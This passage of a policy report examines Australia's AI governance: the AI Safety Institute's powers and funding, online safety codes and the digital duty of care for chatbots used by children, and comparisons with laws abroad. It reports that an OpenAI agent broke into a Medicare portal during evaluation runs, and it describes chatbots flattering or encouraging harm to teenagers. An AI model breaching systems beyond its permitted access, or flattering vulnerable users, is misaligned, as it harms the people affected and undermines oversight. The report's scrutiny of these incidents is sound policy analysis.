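The best argument for relying on existing law is that nobody yet knows enough to write good new laws. Collingridge's dilemma of control, that rules are easy to change only until the need for them is plain, explains both the appeal and the weakness of this argument. By the time a government knows which harms matter, companies have built their products, investors have spent their money, and users have formed habits. In 2022, a rule about how chatbots should treat children would have cost the industry little, but hardly anyone could have said what the rule should be.

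Whether waiting makes sense depends on how quickly useful information arrives and how much harm people suffer in the meantime. A government has more reason to wait when a refund can fix the harm than when a child could die. The Lowy Institute's *Australia bets old laws manage new AI risks* warns that waiting also has a strategic disadvantage, because Australia could end up locked into rules that other countries wrote. But those countries will also make the first mistakes, and Australia, as a small market, can learn from them if it follows what happens there.

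In the plan, the government promised to monitor AI and respond to problems as they arise. Bello y Villarino and Fraser ask how it will do the monitoring. Lawsuits reveal problems slowly, as the Raine case shows. Consumer law already requires suppliers of consumer goods to report deaths and serious injuries linked to their products, so the dispute over whether chatbots are goods also affects how much the government will find out.

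Collingridge advised choosing decisions that are easy to correct. For chatbots, that might mean requiring companies to test their products, keep records and report serious incidents, while leaving bans and detailed design rules until the evidence is better. These duties would add costs, especially for small companies, but parliament could repeal them easily, and they would produce the information needed for later rules. Two of the guardrails the government dropped, on testing and record-keeping, were such duties.

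## What the AI Safety Institute can and cannot do

The government dropped the duties on testing and record-keeping, then relied on the AI Safety Institute to find out what AI models can do. The institute can test models and advise ministers and regulators, but it cannot order a company to change a product or submit one for testing. It therefore depends on companies to cooperate and on regulators to act.

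### Design and leadership

Ministers announced the institute on 25 November 2025, a week before they published the National AI Plan. The Australian AI Safety Institute's *About us* page lists three goals: to test new models and applications, to help regulators and agencies respond to risks and harms, and to shape AI development and governance in Australia's interests. The institute's specialists work with technical partners such as CSIRO and the Australian Signals Directorate, the electronic intelligence agency.

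The Australian Government's plan distinguishes upstream risks from downstream harms. Upstream risks come from what a model can do and how developers build and train it, while downstream harms happen to people when someone uses it. For example, a model's tendency to flatter is an upstream risk, and if the model persuades a teenager to stop seeing friends, that is a downstream harm. The institute produces its own technical findings about upstream risks, but it mostly gathers and shares information about downstream harms because existing regulators remain responsible for them.

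Ministers soon described the institute's role in enforcement more modestly. In November, Ayres and Charlton (2025) promised in *Establishment of Australian AI Safety Institute* that it would have the capability "to ensure AI companies are compliant with Australian law". A week later, the plan gave it the role of supporting existing regulators in ensuring compliance.

In May 2026 the government appointed Kate Conroy, who had led AI work at the Royal Australian Air Force, as the institute's general manager. Michael Noetel, a researcher at the University of Queensland, had told Information Age that the institute needed a leader focused on frontier AI safety with "credibility in Silicon Valley". Conroy had worked on AI in a high-stakes setting, but it is hard to predict from a military career how willing American companies will be to cooperate.

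In *AI Safety Forum*, a speech to researchers in Sydney in July, Charlton said Professor Paul Salmon would start that month as safety science research lead. He said the team included people who had worked at Britain's AI Security Institute and at Google DeepMind, but didn't say how many people it had. The Australian AI Safety Institute also advertised for a head of research and testing. The relevant experience it listed included adversarial testing (trying to make a model misbehave) and interpretability (studying how a model works inside).

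### From a test result to a decision

If the institute's staff suspected a companion chatbot of encouraging self-harm in long conversations with teenagers, they could begin testing it with an ordinary account, as outside researchers have done. But they would need the company's help to test a new version before release or to see how the model behaves without its safeguards.

The institute has memorandums of understanding with frontier AI labs, but such agreements are usually not legally binding, and its website doesn't name the labs or give the terms. The maker of a small companion app may have no agreement with the institute. If a company refuses to help, the staff can examine only what any customer can see. Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the government proposed requiring companies to allow independent evaluation,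 but only for frontier AI.

If the tests revealed a problem, the staff would write advice that might go no further than the minister's office. The government promised in the plan that the institute would publish safety research, but not that it would publish its advice or its test results for particular products. Freedom of information law might not make these public either, because it can exempt Cabinet material and advice that officials give while a decision is being made. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2026) used both exemptions when it released a submission to ministers about setting up the institute, and blacked out part of the recommendation and key points.

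Walsh welcomed the institute but complained about lost independence, which matters most for the institute's advice to regulators. The government calls this advice "independent", and it may well be independent of AI companies, but not of the minister, whose department also promotes investment in AI.

Even if the advice is released, a regulator would still have to take responsibility for the chatbot. The chatbot might come partly under the eSafety Commissioner, the ACCC and the Therapeutic Goods Administration, and each could reasonably expect another to deal with it. The institute can bring them together, since coordination is part of its job, but it can't assign the case to one of them.

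The regulator would then have to prove that the company broke the law. The institute's tests could help show that the chatbot gives dangerous answers repeatedly and not just in one unusual conversation. But the regulator might have more urgent cases, or the law might not prohibit what the chatbot did. Under the plan, regulators report gaps in the law to the institute, which can advise ministers to fill them. Parliament must pass any new law. The government set no deadline for any of these steps and did not require anyone to explain a decision not to act.

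In the first incident of its kind in Australia, an OpenAI agent broke into a Medicare statistics portal on 19 June 2026. OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, on 10 September. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the institute and the Prime Minister's office learned of the breach on 19 September, 92 days after it happened.

OpenAI accounts for 83 of those days. Its security team documented the breach only in August, after reviewing billions of evaluation and training runs, and then took almost another month to send the email, which went to an inbox for tip-offs from the public. Services Australia's staff found it there a day and a half later and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September, about four days before the institute found out. It made sense to alert the agency with the faulty portal first, but either OpenAI or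 Services Australia could have told the institute much sooner.

### Funding compared with Britain and Canada

The institute has $29.9 million over four years, including $3.5 million in 2025–26, according to AAP. Parliament of Australia's *Table Request from Canavan to Secretary DISR* gives a total of $29.8 million and adds $7.9 million a year from 2029–30. After 2025–26, about $8.8 million a year remains for the next three years. If each employee cost $250,000 a year including overheads, an invented but plausible figure, that would pay for 35 people and leave nothing for computing.

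Pocock challenged Ayres about this at Senate estimates. The Senate Economics Legislation Committee's *Proof Committee Hansard* (2026) dates the industry department's hearing to 2 June. AAP's report of the exchange compares Australia's four-year total with one year of British funding and five years of Canadian funding. The table converts these figures to a common basis, using rounded populations.

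| Institute | Reported funding | Average per year | Population | Per person per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | $29.9 million over four years | $7.5 million | 28 million | 27 cents |
| Britain | $120 million a year | $120 million | 70 million | $1.71 |
| Canada | $50 million over five years | $10 million | 41 million | 24 cents |

Britain therefore spends about 16 times as much as Australia in total and six times as much per person. Canada spends a third more in total but slightly less per person. These ratios are approximate because AAP cites no official budget for the British or Canadian figure. The Canadian figure is probably in Canadian dollars, but the two currencies are close enough in value that Australia and Canada would still spend roughly the same per person after conversion.

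Pocock's criticism is therefore fair for Britain but weak for Canada. For testing, total funding matters more than funding per person, because a thorough test of a model costs about the same in a small country as in a large one. But a small country can use a larger one's results without paying to repeat every test.

Pocock also asked why the government had not publicly announced Conroy's appointment, and said it was "really out of step with most Australians" on AI. Ayres replied that the institute had received "substantial investment", was still recruiting, and would become stronger over time. His comparison with the foreign institutes is accurate for Britain, where the UK AI Security Institute is a directorate of the science and technology department, but it is not an answer to the question about money.

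Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, wanted a much larger institute. In April, *Supercharging our AI Safety Institute now could make all the difference* (Chaney, 2026) proposed funding of up to $100 million a year, compared with a federal budget of $735 billion. That would be about $3.57 per person, twice what Britain spends. She also argued that Australia could become a leader in a growing AI safety industry. A smaller increase could still pay for much more testing.

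### What the institute has announced and published

Ministers have announced more than the institute has shown publicly. Charlton said in July that the institute was "already inside the engine rooms of frontier AI" and had started testing models with partners in its first month. *AI Consumer safety priorities*, a joint ministerial release by Rowland, Wells and colleagues, also in July, said that testing had begun. Neither statement named a model, described a test or gave a result. It is also unclear whether any company had given the institute a model before release, which would be much stronger evidence of access than testing a product already on sale.

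The institute has taken on two main research projects. The first, with the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, concerns risks that arise when many AI agents interact. For example, a false statement or malicious instruction can spread from agent to agent even if each company involved has followed the rules. In July, Charlton said this project was under way, while the ministers called it finalised in their release that month. It may have finished between the two statements.

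CSIRO leads the second project, with support from the institute and British partners. It concerns alignment, or making AI systems do what people intend, and especially how people can supervise systems that carry out complex tasks with little oversight. Charlton expected results by the end of 2026. Both projects address serious problems, and the work on agents looks more relevant since the Medicare breach.

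The Department of Industry, Science and Resources has published two joint testing exercises from an international network of government AI institutes, both older than the Australian institute. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (February 2025), to which CSIRO researchers contributed, covers how well models follow safety rules in different languages. *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (July 2025) covers the risk that AI agents leak sensitive information, commit fraud or assist cyberattacks. Britain, Singapore and Japan led both exercises, which were meant mainly to improve testing methods. They show that Australia had some expertise to build on, but they are not evidence of what the institute has achieved.

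Britain's institute, which is several years older, publishes findings about named models. For example, it reported that two leading open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched the cyber capabilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier. A regulator can use this kind of result to judge how long it has before dangerous capabilities become widely available. The UK government (2025) says its institute has the largest testing team of any government-backed AI body.

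Australia signed agreements with the British and Canadian institutes in May 2026, when its own was still being set up. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources says that under the British agreement, the two sides aim to share information about AI capabilities and risks, exchange testing methods and do joint research. The UK AI Security Institute's *Deepening our partnership with the Australian AI Safety Institute* also emphasises evaluation methods and research findings. Neither summary mentions shared access to unreleased models.

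This cooperation is the best argument that the institute can do useful work on a small budget. Its staff don't need to repeat a British test of whether a model can help someone carry out a cyberattack, because the result would be much the same in Australia. But British researchers are unlikely to check whether a chatbot gives a suicidal teenager in Brisbane the number of an Australian helpline.

### Whether its work covers children

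The institute's mandate is broad enough to cover cases where a chatbot harms a child. Downstream harms cover the effects of AI on anyone, and the institute says it will gain insights into how AI affects "families, communities, businesses and society". But it doesn't mention a programme on children when describing its work, and neither of its two main research projects is about them.

The people who welcomed the institute wanted different things from it. UNICEF Australia had campaigned for an AI safety capability "with children at its heart". John Livingstone, its head of digital policy, wanted the institute to help protect young people from harms such as deepfakes and "nudify" apps, and to work closely with the eSafety Commissioner and child-rights organisations. Noetel wanted it to focus on frontier AI because other parts of government were already dealing with current risks. The institute's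 budget of about $7.5 million a year is not enough to do both.

Charlton's July speech suggests that the government has mostly chosen to focus the institute on frontier AI. He divided AI safety into two "horizons". He described the near-term one, which included whether companies design chatbots with children's safety in mind, as the work of consumer protection and regulation. The other covered frontier risks, such as systems that pursue goals their developers did not intend, and he presented the institute as the body that would help the government understand these risks. But he also said that good policy must consider both horizons, and the institute's second goal is to support the regulators who deal with everyday harms.

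There is a reasonable case for this division of labour, because the eSafety Commissioner already knows about children and online services, while few Australian agencies can test a model for deception. But the two subjects overlap. Sycophancy, for instance, is a form of misalignment that developers can measure in a model, and it may also endanger distressed teenagers. The institute's job advertisement lists human influence among its research areas, which could include this problem.

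Testing how chatbots respond to teenagers can be inexpensive, as Andrew Clark's small study with simulated teenagers showed. Several times a year, the institute could run similar tests on the chatbots that Australian teenagers use most, using longer conversations and having clinicians judge the answers. It could give the results to the eSafety Commissioner, who has the enforcement powers that the institute lacks.

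## Online safety rules for chatbots that children use

Ministers' best answer to Walsh's warning about young people is the Online Safety Act 2021, which the eSafety Commissioner, Julie Inman Grant, enforces. She registered codes under the Act before Walsh's speech, and on 9 March 2026, 12 days after it, they began to require chatbot companies to protect children from sexual, violent and self-harm material. In November parliament passed a digital duty of care that also covers chatbots. Australia therefore has binding rules to protect children from AI, but the codes do little about how a chatbot treats a lonely or suicidal child, and the duty will probably not apply until late 2027.

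In early December 2026 the main measures stood as follows:

| Measure | Status | Relevance to chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Codes on age-restricted material | In force since March 2026 | Cover chatbots that can produce such material |
| Under-16 social media law | In force since December 2025 | Does not cover a stand-alone chatbot |
| Bill to strengthen the under-16 law | The House passed it in July 2026 and a Senate committee backed it in August | None directly |
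| Offences for sharing sexual deepfakes | In force since 2024 | Apply to the person who shares the image |
| Power to remove "nudify" apps | Parliament passed it in November 2026 | Covers tools that make fake nude images |
| Digital duty of care | Parliament passed it in November 2026, but it has not started | Covers chatbots |
| Changes to privacy, consumer and workplace rules | Ministers listed them as priorities in July 2026 | Mostly indirect |

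### How the industry codes work

Under the Act, the commissioner must first ask industry bodies to draft a code. She can register it if she is satisfied that it provides "appropriate community safeguards", according to her office, eSafety. Registration makes the code enforceable. If a draft falls short, she can write an industry standard herself, as eSafety's *Background to the Age-Restricted Codes* explains.

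The commissioner's first codes and standards covered the worst material, such as child sexual abuse and pro-terror content. eSafety's *Overview of the Phase 2 Industry Codes* (2025) dates them between December 2023 and December 2024. Nine later codes concern material that adults may lawfully see but children should not. eSafety's *Online Safety Codes and Standards* shows that she registered six of the nine, including those for app stores, social media and most other websites and apps, on 9 September 2025. Chatbots come under these six. eSafety's *New industry codes seek to take on AI chatbots that encourage suicide* called companion chatbots a "clear and present danger" and described them as mostly unregulated.

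A company that breaches a code faces a fine only if it disobeys a direction from the commissioner to comply. A court can then impose a penalty of up to $49.5 million, according to eSafety's *Age-Restricted Material Codes* (2026). eSafety looks for systemic failures and cannot resolve individual disputes. If a parent complained that a chatbot had given their child instructions for self-harm, the complaint might help to start an investigation, but the family would get no compensation from it.

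Companies know what their products can do, so it makes some sense to let them write the first draft of the rules, but they also have an interest in keeping those rules cheap to follow. Farthing (2026), in *The National AI Plan & Children's rights*, calls industry-drafted codes "notoriously lacking" in their protection of children's rights. The commissioner can limit this problem by rejecting drafts, but only if she is willing to do so.

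### What the codes require of chatbots

The codes cover pornography, high-impact violence, and material that instructs people in self-harm, suicide or disordered eating. These categories come from the national classification scheme, which also rates films and games. The requirements focus on images and videos but also apply to AI-generated material, including in conversations with companion chatbots.

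A chatbot company must check users' ages if its product can generate age-restricted material and lacks appropriate safeguards. In practice, the company can either block the material or keep children out. The maker of a sexual role-play app would probably choose age checks, because sexual material is the app's purpose. The maker of a general chatbot could rely on safeguards and continue to serve teenagers.

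Companies may check ages in any appropriate way, and the codes do not require government identity documents. eSafety says companies do not have to share information about users with the government. Most of the age-check requirements started in March. Search engines had until 27 June to introduce some of theirs, and app stores had until 9 September.

Farthing's paper, which draws on a workshop with 16 experts in children's rights, consumer law, online safety and AI, objects that this approach "places a lot of policy eggs in the age gating basket". If the age checks fail, a child may have little other protection. The paper also argues that 16- and 17-year-olds get no protection once they are above a minimum age. That criticism applies more to the under-16 social media law than to the codes, which restrict material for everyone under 18.

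The codes are a real improvement in dealing with the worst responses in the lawsuits against OpenAI. If a chatbot gives a 15-year-old instructions for suicide, the commissioner can now act without waiting for a test case on negligence or consumer law. But a chatbot can also harm a child without giving any instructions. For example, ChatGPT offered to be the place where someone "actually sees" Adam Raine, and a classification scheme for films would not restrict anything in that sentence.

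### Enforcement and sexual deepfakes

In October 2025, before the codes took effect, the commissioner sent legal notices to four companion chatbot companies, including the maker of Character.AI. The notices required them to explain how they protected children from harms such as sexual conversations and encouragement of suicide. She can use such a notice to make a company answer, but not to make it change its product. In April 2026 her office named chatbots that can generate sexually explicit and other harmful material as one of its first three priorities under the codes.

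The clearest results so far concern "nudify" services, which use AI to turn ordinary photographs of people into fake nudes. After enforcement action, eight of the most widely used services either withdrew from Australia or introduced age restrictions and stricter standards, according to The Queenslander's *Watchdog warns kids at risk from surging AI deepfakes* (2026). This shows that an Australian regulator can change what foreign AI companies do. The same approach is less certain to work on general chatbots, because nudify services have an obvious harmful use and few defenders.

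The commissioner's powers apply to companies, while criminal law applies to the people who share the images. Sharing a sexual deepfake of an adult without consent has been a federal crime since 2024, with a maximum sentence of six years in prison, or seven if the offender also made the image. Older laws on child abuse material cover sexual deepfakes of children. In schools, teenage boys have made such images of girls from publicly available photographs. The commissioner's office has helped introduce a school-based system for reporting the deepfakes.

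Rintoul reported in *Deepfake abuse app ban* that the communications minister, Anika Wells, announced plans in September 2025 to ban nudify apps. The ban became part of the government's September 2026 draft of the duty of care bill, *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (Australian Government, 2026), which let the commissioner order app stores and search engines to remove such an app, or links to it, within 24 hours. This is practical because the makers of these apps may be harder to find than Apple and Google. The draft applied to apps designed or mainly used to make fake nudes, so a developer could not avoid it by calling the product a photo editor. This power would not cover a general image generator that people only sometimes misuse.

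The rules still do not fully cover non-sexual deepfakes. The commissioner's office told parliament's AI inquiry that a face swap or fake dance video can cause deep distress, but that the office may be unable to seek its removal unless it is serious enough for one of the office's complaint schemes. Senator Pocock introduced a private bill in November 2025 to let victims of deepfakes sue for emotional harm, according to Dundas Lawyers' *Artificial intelligence law*.

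### The under-16 social media law

Since 10 December 2025, certain social media platforms have had to take reasonable steps to stop children under 16 from having accounts. *Online Safety Amendment (Social Media Minimum Age) Bill 2024* (Fraser and Griffiths) notes that parliament left the commissioner to write guidelines on those steps. The law applies to services with a significant purpose of letting users interact with one another. A teenager who talks to ChatGPT is interacting with a machine, so the law does not require OpenAI to turn them away. The law may keep some children from using a chatbot built into a social media app if they need an account to use it.

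In January 2026 the government announced that platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts. That figure doesn't measure how many children left social media, because a child can open a new account with a false date of birth. Wells later admitted that the law had not worked well enough. In the Australian Government's *Doorstop Canberra*, she told journalists that everyone agreed "more under-16s" should be off social media, and that the commissioner needed to take large technology companies to court.

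On 1 July, the House of Representatives passed a bill to strengthen enforcement, according to Digital Policy Alert's *House of Representatives passed Online Safety Amendment*. The bill would give the commissioner more power to demand documents and would double the maximum penalties. In August, a Senate committee recommended passing it, though MLex's *Australian Senate inquiry backs stronger enforcement powers for social-media ban* (2026) reports that the committee acknowledged concerns that the new powers could reach children and parents. By then, Facebook and TikTok were under investigation, according to The Nightly's *Australia social media ban*.

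This experience matters for chatbots because the codes also rely on age checks. Sophie Scamps, an independent member of parliament, argues that a child who lies about their age enters a platform designed for adults and loses any safeguards meant for children (Scamps, in *Speaking to the Strengthening Enforcement for Social Media Minimum Age Bill*). The same could happen with a chatbot that gives its more cautious answers only to users identified as under 18. Companies can reduce the risk by giving careful answers about suicide to everyone.

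### The July 2026 priorities

On 20 July 2026 six ministers published a list of AI consumer safety priorities, which Rowland and colleagues presented as part of the National AI Plan. There were five:

- a digital duty of care for AI companies and other online services
- consultation on a second round of privacy reform
- AI safety at work, through a forum of government, business and unions
- possible changes to consumer law, covering personalised prices based on surveillance and AI agents that shop for people
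- a framework for automated decisions by federal agencies

Only the duty of care was likely to change much about how chatbots interact with children. Privacy reform could limit what a company does with the private information a teenager shares with its chatbot, but it would not limit what the chatbot says in reply.

The legal scholar Henry Fraser argues that the list consisted mostly of old policies that the government had neglected. These included the duty of care and the regulation of automated decisions, which a royal commission had recommended in July 2023 after Robodebt, an unlawful automated welfare debt scheme. He also complains that nobody had explained how the priorities fitted together or who would coordinate them. The Prime Minister was setting up an Office of AI, but its powers and its relationship with the AI Safety Institute were unclear.

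Fraser is right about coherence, since the list gave four ministers responsibility for five loosely related projects. A chatbot that children use could involve three of them, because online safety, privacy and consumer law each have a different minister. Fraser's objection that the policies are old is weaker, because an old promise is still worth keeping. Fraser called the duty of care a "possible bright spot" but doubted whether the government would deliver it, and Parliament passed it four months later.

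### The digital duty of care

Much of the earlier law deals with particular kinds of material, often after someone complains. Under the new duty, companies must look for risks and reduce them before anyone is hurt, as the law firm Gadens explains. A review required by the Online Safety Act found that the online safety framework had not kept pace with rapid change, according to the Office of Impact Analysis' *Digital Duty of Care Model for Online Safety* (2026). That finding supports Walsh's criticism, because the Act was one of the existing laws the National AI Plan relied on.

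The Labor government introduced the bill on 15 October 2026. On 24 November, it made a deal with the Greens, a minor party, to get the bill through the Senate. The bill passed parliament the next day, by 36 votes to 23 in the Senate and 97 to 43 in the House. The American network ABC News confirms in *Australia passes online safety law, putting Big Tech at risk* (2026) that the bill covers AI chatbots.

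Under the duty in the September draft, which parliament later amended, a company must provide a safe online environment "so far as is reasonably practicable". It must protect everyone from seriously harmful material and conduct, including encouragement of suicide or self-harm. It must also protect children from a longer list of harms, such as pornography, encouragement of disordered eating, and anything else that could seriously harm a child. In an example involving a chatbot, Wells described girls who received advice on living on 600 calories a day (Australian Government's *Press conference Canberra*).

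To decide what is reasonably practicable, a company must weigh how likely and how severe the harm is, what it knows or ought to know, and the ways available to reduce the risk. It can then consider whether the cost, or the loss of users' privacy, would be grossly disproportionate. This test gives chatbot companies some guidance on whether staff should read a teenager's messages, which the mandatory guardrails left open. The answer depends on how serious the danger is and whether a less intrusive method would work.

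The draft also required a written risk assessment at least once a year and before any change that could create new risks. Companies would have to keep each assessment for six years and give it to the commissioner within 30 days if she asked. If such a rule had applied in April 2025, OpenAI would probably have had to consider the effect on children before releasing the GPT-4o update that it later withdrew for excessive flattery. For online services, the rule restores much of what the dropped guardrails on risk management and record-keeping would have required.

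Penalties are much higher than under the codes. The government first proposed a maximum of $109 million, and the Greens negotiated an increase to 5 per cent of a company's global revenue. The percentage exceeds the original figure only for companies with revenue above about $2.2 billion:

0.05 × $2.18 billion = $109 million

Information Age's *Digital Duty of Care could cost Big Tech billions* (2026) gives the penalty as $109 million or up to 5 per cent of revenue. The fixed amount matters for companion apps because a small company could treat 5 per cent of its revenue as a cost of doing business.

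The Greens also obtained a right for people to sue companies directly. Tina Popa, a legal scholar at RMIT University, noted that the original framework had no dedicated right to compensation (So, 2026, *Parliament passes Digital Duty of Care legislation*). She described the new right as one against social media companies, whereas Information Age reported that it also covers AI. If it does, the Brisbane family could sue whether or not a chatbot counts as goods under consumer law, but they would probably still have to prove that the chatbot caused the injury.

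Under the draft, the duty would start and the industry codes would end 12 months after royal assent, the formal step that makes a bill law. The codes therefore remain the main protection until about the end of 2027. After that, companies will have to meet a broader but less specific obligation. The Senate Environment and Communications Legislation Committee's *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026) lists age checks among the bill's provisions, so the checks may continue in some form.

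The opposition leader, Angus Taylor, has promised to repeal the law if his party wins the 2028 election, calling it an attack on free speech. The American ambassador, David Brat, warned that vaguely defined harms would lead platforms to censor lawful speech. This concern is serious for social media, where a company that fears a large fine may delete lawful posts, but weaker for chatbots, where the company would mostly be changing the output of its own product. Adults could still face restrictions if companies found it easier to apply the rules for children to everyone.

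### Emotional dependence, flattery and distress

Kate Chaney, the MP who wanted a larger AI Safety Institute, persuaded the government to add emotional dependence to the duty of care. Her amendment covers chatbot conduct that "simulates emotional intimacy" and encourages a child to depend on the chatbot "in place of human relationships". Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Chatbot Emotional Intimacy Ban Bill Passes House* (2026) reports that, the night before the House vote, Albanese told an audience that stories of people calling a chatbot their best friend should be a "huge wake up call" for parliament. Children may still use chatbots, as Telecompaper's *Australia tightens digital safety rules with new AI chatbot restrictions* points out.

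The wording covers only chatbots that both simulate intimacy and encourage dependence that takes the place of human relationships. An app that tells a 13-year-old it loves her and that her friends don't understand her would probably meet the test. A homework assistant that is warm and always available might not, even if a lonely teenager came to rely on it. The narrow wording avoids outlawing ordinary friendliness, but the commissioner will have to decide whether a child withdrew from friends because of a chatbot or already had few friends.

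Applied to the 15-year-old in Brisbane, the two sets of rules would probably work like this:

| What the chatbot does | Codes, now in force | Duty of care, once it starts |
|---|---|---|
| Gives instructions for self-harm | Covered | Covered |
| Poses as a partner and discourages real friendships | Covered only if it also produces restricted material | Probably covered by Chaney's amendment |
| Endorses a bad plan to please the user | Usually not covered | Covered if it could seriously harm a child |
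| Ignores signs of distress or gives a useless reply | Not covered | Unclear |

The draft did not mention flattery, which is difficult to regulate because most of it is harmless. It did require protection from harms associated with a service's design features, but its examples were features of social media, such as recommendation systems and endless feeds. The list was not exhaustive, so the commissioner could argue that a tendency to agree with users is also a design feature. A company could reply that flattery is an unintended result of training. The commissioner could strengthen her position by publishing guidelines that tell companies to test for flattery and include the results in their risk assessments.

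Most of the rules in the draft concern material that encourages or promotes harm, but a chatbot can also fail a suicidal child by changing the subject. The general duty to provide a safe environment might cover this, though neither the codes nor the draft defines a good response. A rule requiring every chatbot to give a crisis number would be easy to enforce, but the many referrals in the Raine case suggest that it would not be enough. A better rule would probably require companies to have clinicians test chatbots in long conversations, and to fix the failures the clinicians find.

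Parliament has now provided several things that Farthing's paper called for, including a broad duty to replace the codes. The Senate committee's report also lists schemes for research access to data and the use of "sock puppet identities", or invented accounts, which could make it easier to test how chatbots treat children. Farthing's paper also argued that children have rights to take part in decisions and to benefit from technology, and that lawmakers should not treat them only as potential victims. It called for the AI Safety Institute to make children's safety, privacy and participation core priorities from the start.

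## How Australia's AI laws and spending compare with other countries

Walsh asked two versions of his question about what makes Australia "so special". The version in UNSW's report of the speech is about new laws, while the one in the press release UNSW issued beforehand is about investment.

Australia has no general AI law that binds companies, and neither do Japan, Taiwan, Britain or the United States. The European Union and South Korea have such laws, but both have postponed part of their effect. Walsh is probably right that Australia invests less than Canada and Singapore, but one of the two ratios he gives is hard to reconcile with published budgets.

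### Which laws bind companies

In early December 2026 the main laws were these:

| Place | Main duty on companies | Enforcer | Maximum penalty | Delay or weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Avoid nine banned practices; label AI content; document general-purpose models | AI Office and national authorities | €35 million or 7% of global turnover | High-risk rules start in December 2027 and August 2028 |
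| South Korea | Tell users about AI; manage the risks of high-impact and very large systems | Science ministry | 30 million won (about US$20,400) | Fines mostly deferred for at least a year |
| Japan | None that is binding | None | None | Relies on cooperation |
| Taiwan | None yet | Existing regulators, under other laws | None of its own | Detailed rules still to come |
| Britain | Online safety duties, for some chatbots | Ofcom | 10% of global revenue | Many stand-alone chatbots fall outside |
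| California: companion chatbots | Disclose that it is AI; have a protocol for suicidal users | Injured users, who can sue | Actual damages or US$1,000 per violation, whichever is greater | Reports to the state start in July 2027 |
| California: frontier AI | Publish a safety framework; report serious incidents | State attorney general | US$1 million per violation | Heaviest duties cover only the largest developers |
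| Australia | Keep restricted material from children | eSafety Commissioner | $49.5 million | Broader duty of care has not started |

The EU has gone furthest. Its AI Act sorts systems by risk, and the European Commission's *AI Act* page lists nine practices that the Act bans, including harmful manipulation and the exploitation of people's vulnerabilities. Eight of the bans took effect in February 2025. The ninth, on "nudification" apps and AI that generates child abuse material, took effect on 2 December 2026. The Commission argues that the Act is needed because existing legislation gives some protection but is "insufficient" for the specific challenges of AI. Australia's National AI Plan is based on the opposite premise.

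The Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or scores exams, are its closest equivalent to Australia's mandatory guardrails. They were due in August 2026, but the EU wasn't ready. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a regularly updated timeline, the Commission asked Europe's standards bodies in May 2023 for technical standards that companies could follow to show they comply. The bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and had published one standard by October 2026. Because of these delays, lawmakers passed an amending law, known as the Digital Omnibus, that postponed the rules to December 2027 for most stand-alone systems and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) says the amendment took effect on 27 July, six days before the old deadline.

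Critics of regulation can fairly cite this delay as a warning. If Australia had passed guardrails in 2025 modelled on the European rules, its companies might have had to comply before anyone had written the standards. But the EU postponed its high-risk rules without repealing them, and it strengthened the Act elsewhere. The same amendment added banned practices and gave the AI Office, the European Commission's enforcement unit, a larger role, according to *EU AI Act Update* (2026) by the American law firm Orrick. Raposo, a legal scholar who thinks the Act demands too much, complains in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the changes are "more cosmetic than real".

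*EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports the European Commission's estimate that compliance will add costs of €23,850 to €40,400 (roughly $40,000 to $70,000) for each of certain high-risk systems. That amount would be negligible for a bank but noticeable for a small software company with several products. The estimate is a closer guide to what the guardrails might have cost than the studies of European privacy law that the Productivity Commission relied on.

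South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Jie (2026), in *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*, writes that it covers only high-impact AI, the most powerful models, and transparency for AI that generates content. According to *South Korea AI Basic Act*, the International Trade Administration's guide for American exporters, companies must tell users in advance that they are dealing with generative or high-impact AI. Companies with high-impact systems may also need risk plans, human oversight and records, much as under the Australian guardrails. Further safety duties apply to a model based on criteria that include using more than 10^26 operations to train it.

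South Korea's penalties are very small, with a maximum fine of 30 million won, according to the Daily Star's *South Korea rolls out new law to regulate AI*. One of the tests for whether a foreign company must appoint a representative in South Korea is annual revenue of at least 1 trillion won, and the maximum fine is 0.003 per cent of that amount. The science ministry is also deferring most fines and investigations for at least a year. Stimson Center's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act* describes the government's preparations during 2025 as insufficient. South Korea has the kind of law Walsh wanted, but so far it provides little evidence of whether such a law changes what companies do.

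### Laws that mainly coordinate policy

Japan and Taiwan have new AI laws, but neither law imposes an enforceable duty on companies. Both places often appear in lists of those with new AI laws, and Bello y Villarino and Fraser mention them alongside South Korea.

Japan's parliament passed its AI law in May 2025. OECD's *Act on Promotion of Research, Development, and Utilization of Artificial Intelligence-Related Technologies* (2026) describes the aim as promoting research and use, not strict regulation. Businesses that use AI are supposed to try to become more efficient, create new industries and cooperate with government measures, but Hogan Lovells' *APAC AI Monitor* (2025) says these responsibilities are non-binding and carry no penalty. The law's main product is a national plan, which the Cabinet first adopted on 23 December 2025, according to Japan's Cabinet Office (2026). Australia had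 published its own national plan three weeks earlier, without first passing a law.

Taiwan's AI Basic Act, in force since 14 January 2026, places its duties on the government. Tseng and Cheng, in *The Artificial Intelligence Basic Act is promulgated and enters into force*, note that officials must prioritise the best interests of minors when they regulate AI products, and that high-risk products will eventually have to carry warnings. Li and Hsiung write in *AI Watch* that the Act imposes no obligations on the private sector and has no penalties of its own. An injured person would have to rely on Taiwan's consumer and civil law, as the Brisbane family would in Australia.

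Taiwan has still committed to more than Australia did in Action 7. Its government must define who is liable for harm from high-risk AI and set up compensation or insurance, which would help with the problem of proof that defeats many claims under existing law. Work has begun, but a family harmed by a chatbot in December 2026 could not yet use any of these measures. The law firm Morrison Foerster lists a first version of a risk classification framework, and Taipei Times (2026) reported in May that the cabinet was establishing a committee to oversee the Act.

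### Britain and the United States

Britain's position is the closest to Australia's. The governing Labour Party's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for "the handful of companies" building the most powerful models, but IAPP's *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda but no AI bill* reports that the government's legislative programme for 2026 contained no AI bill. Britain relies on existing regulators and a safety institute much larger than Australia's.

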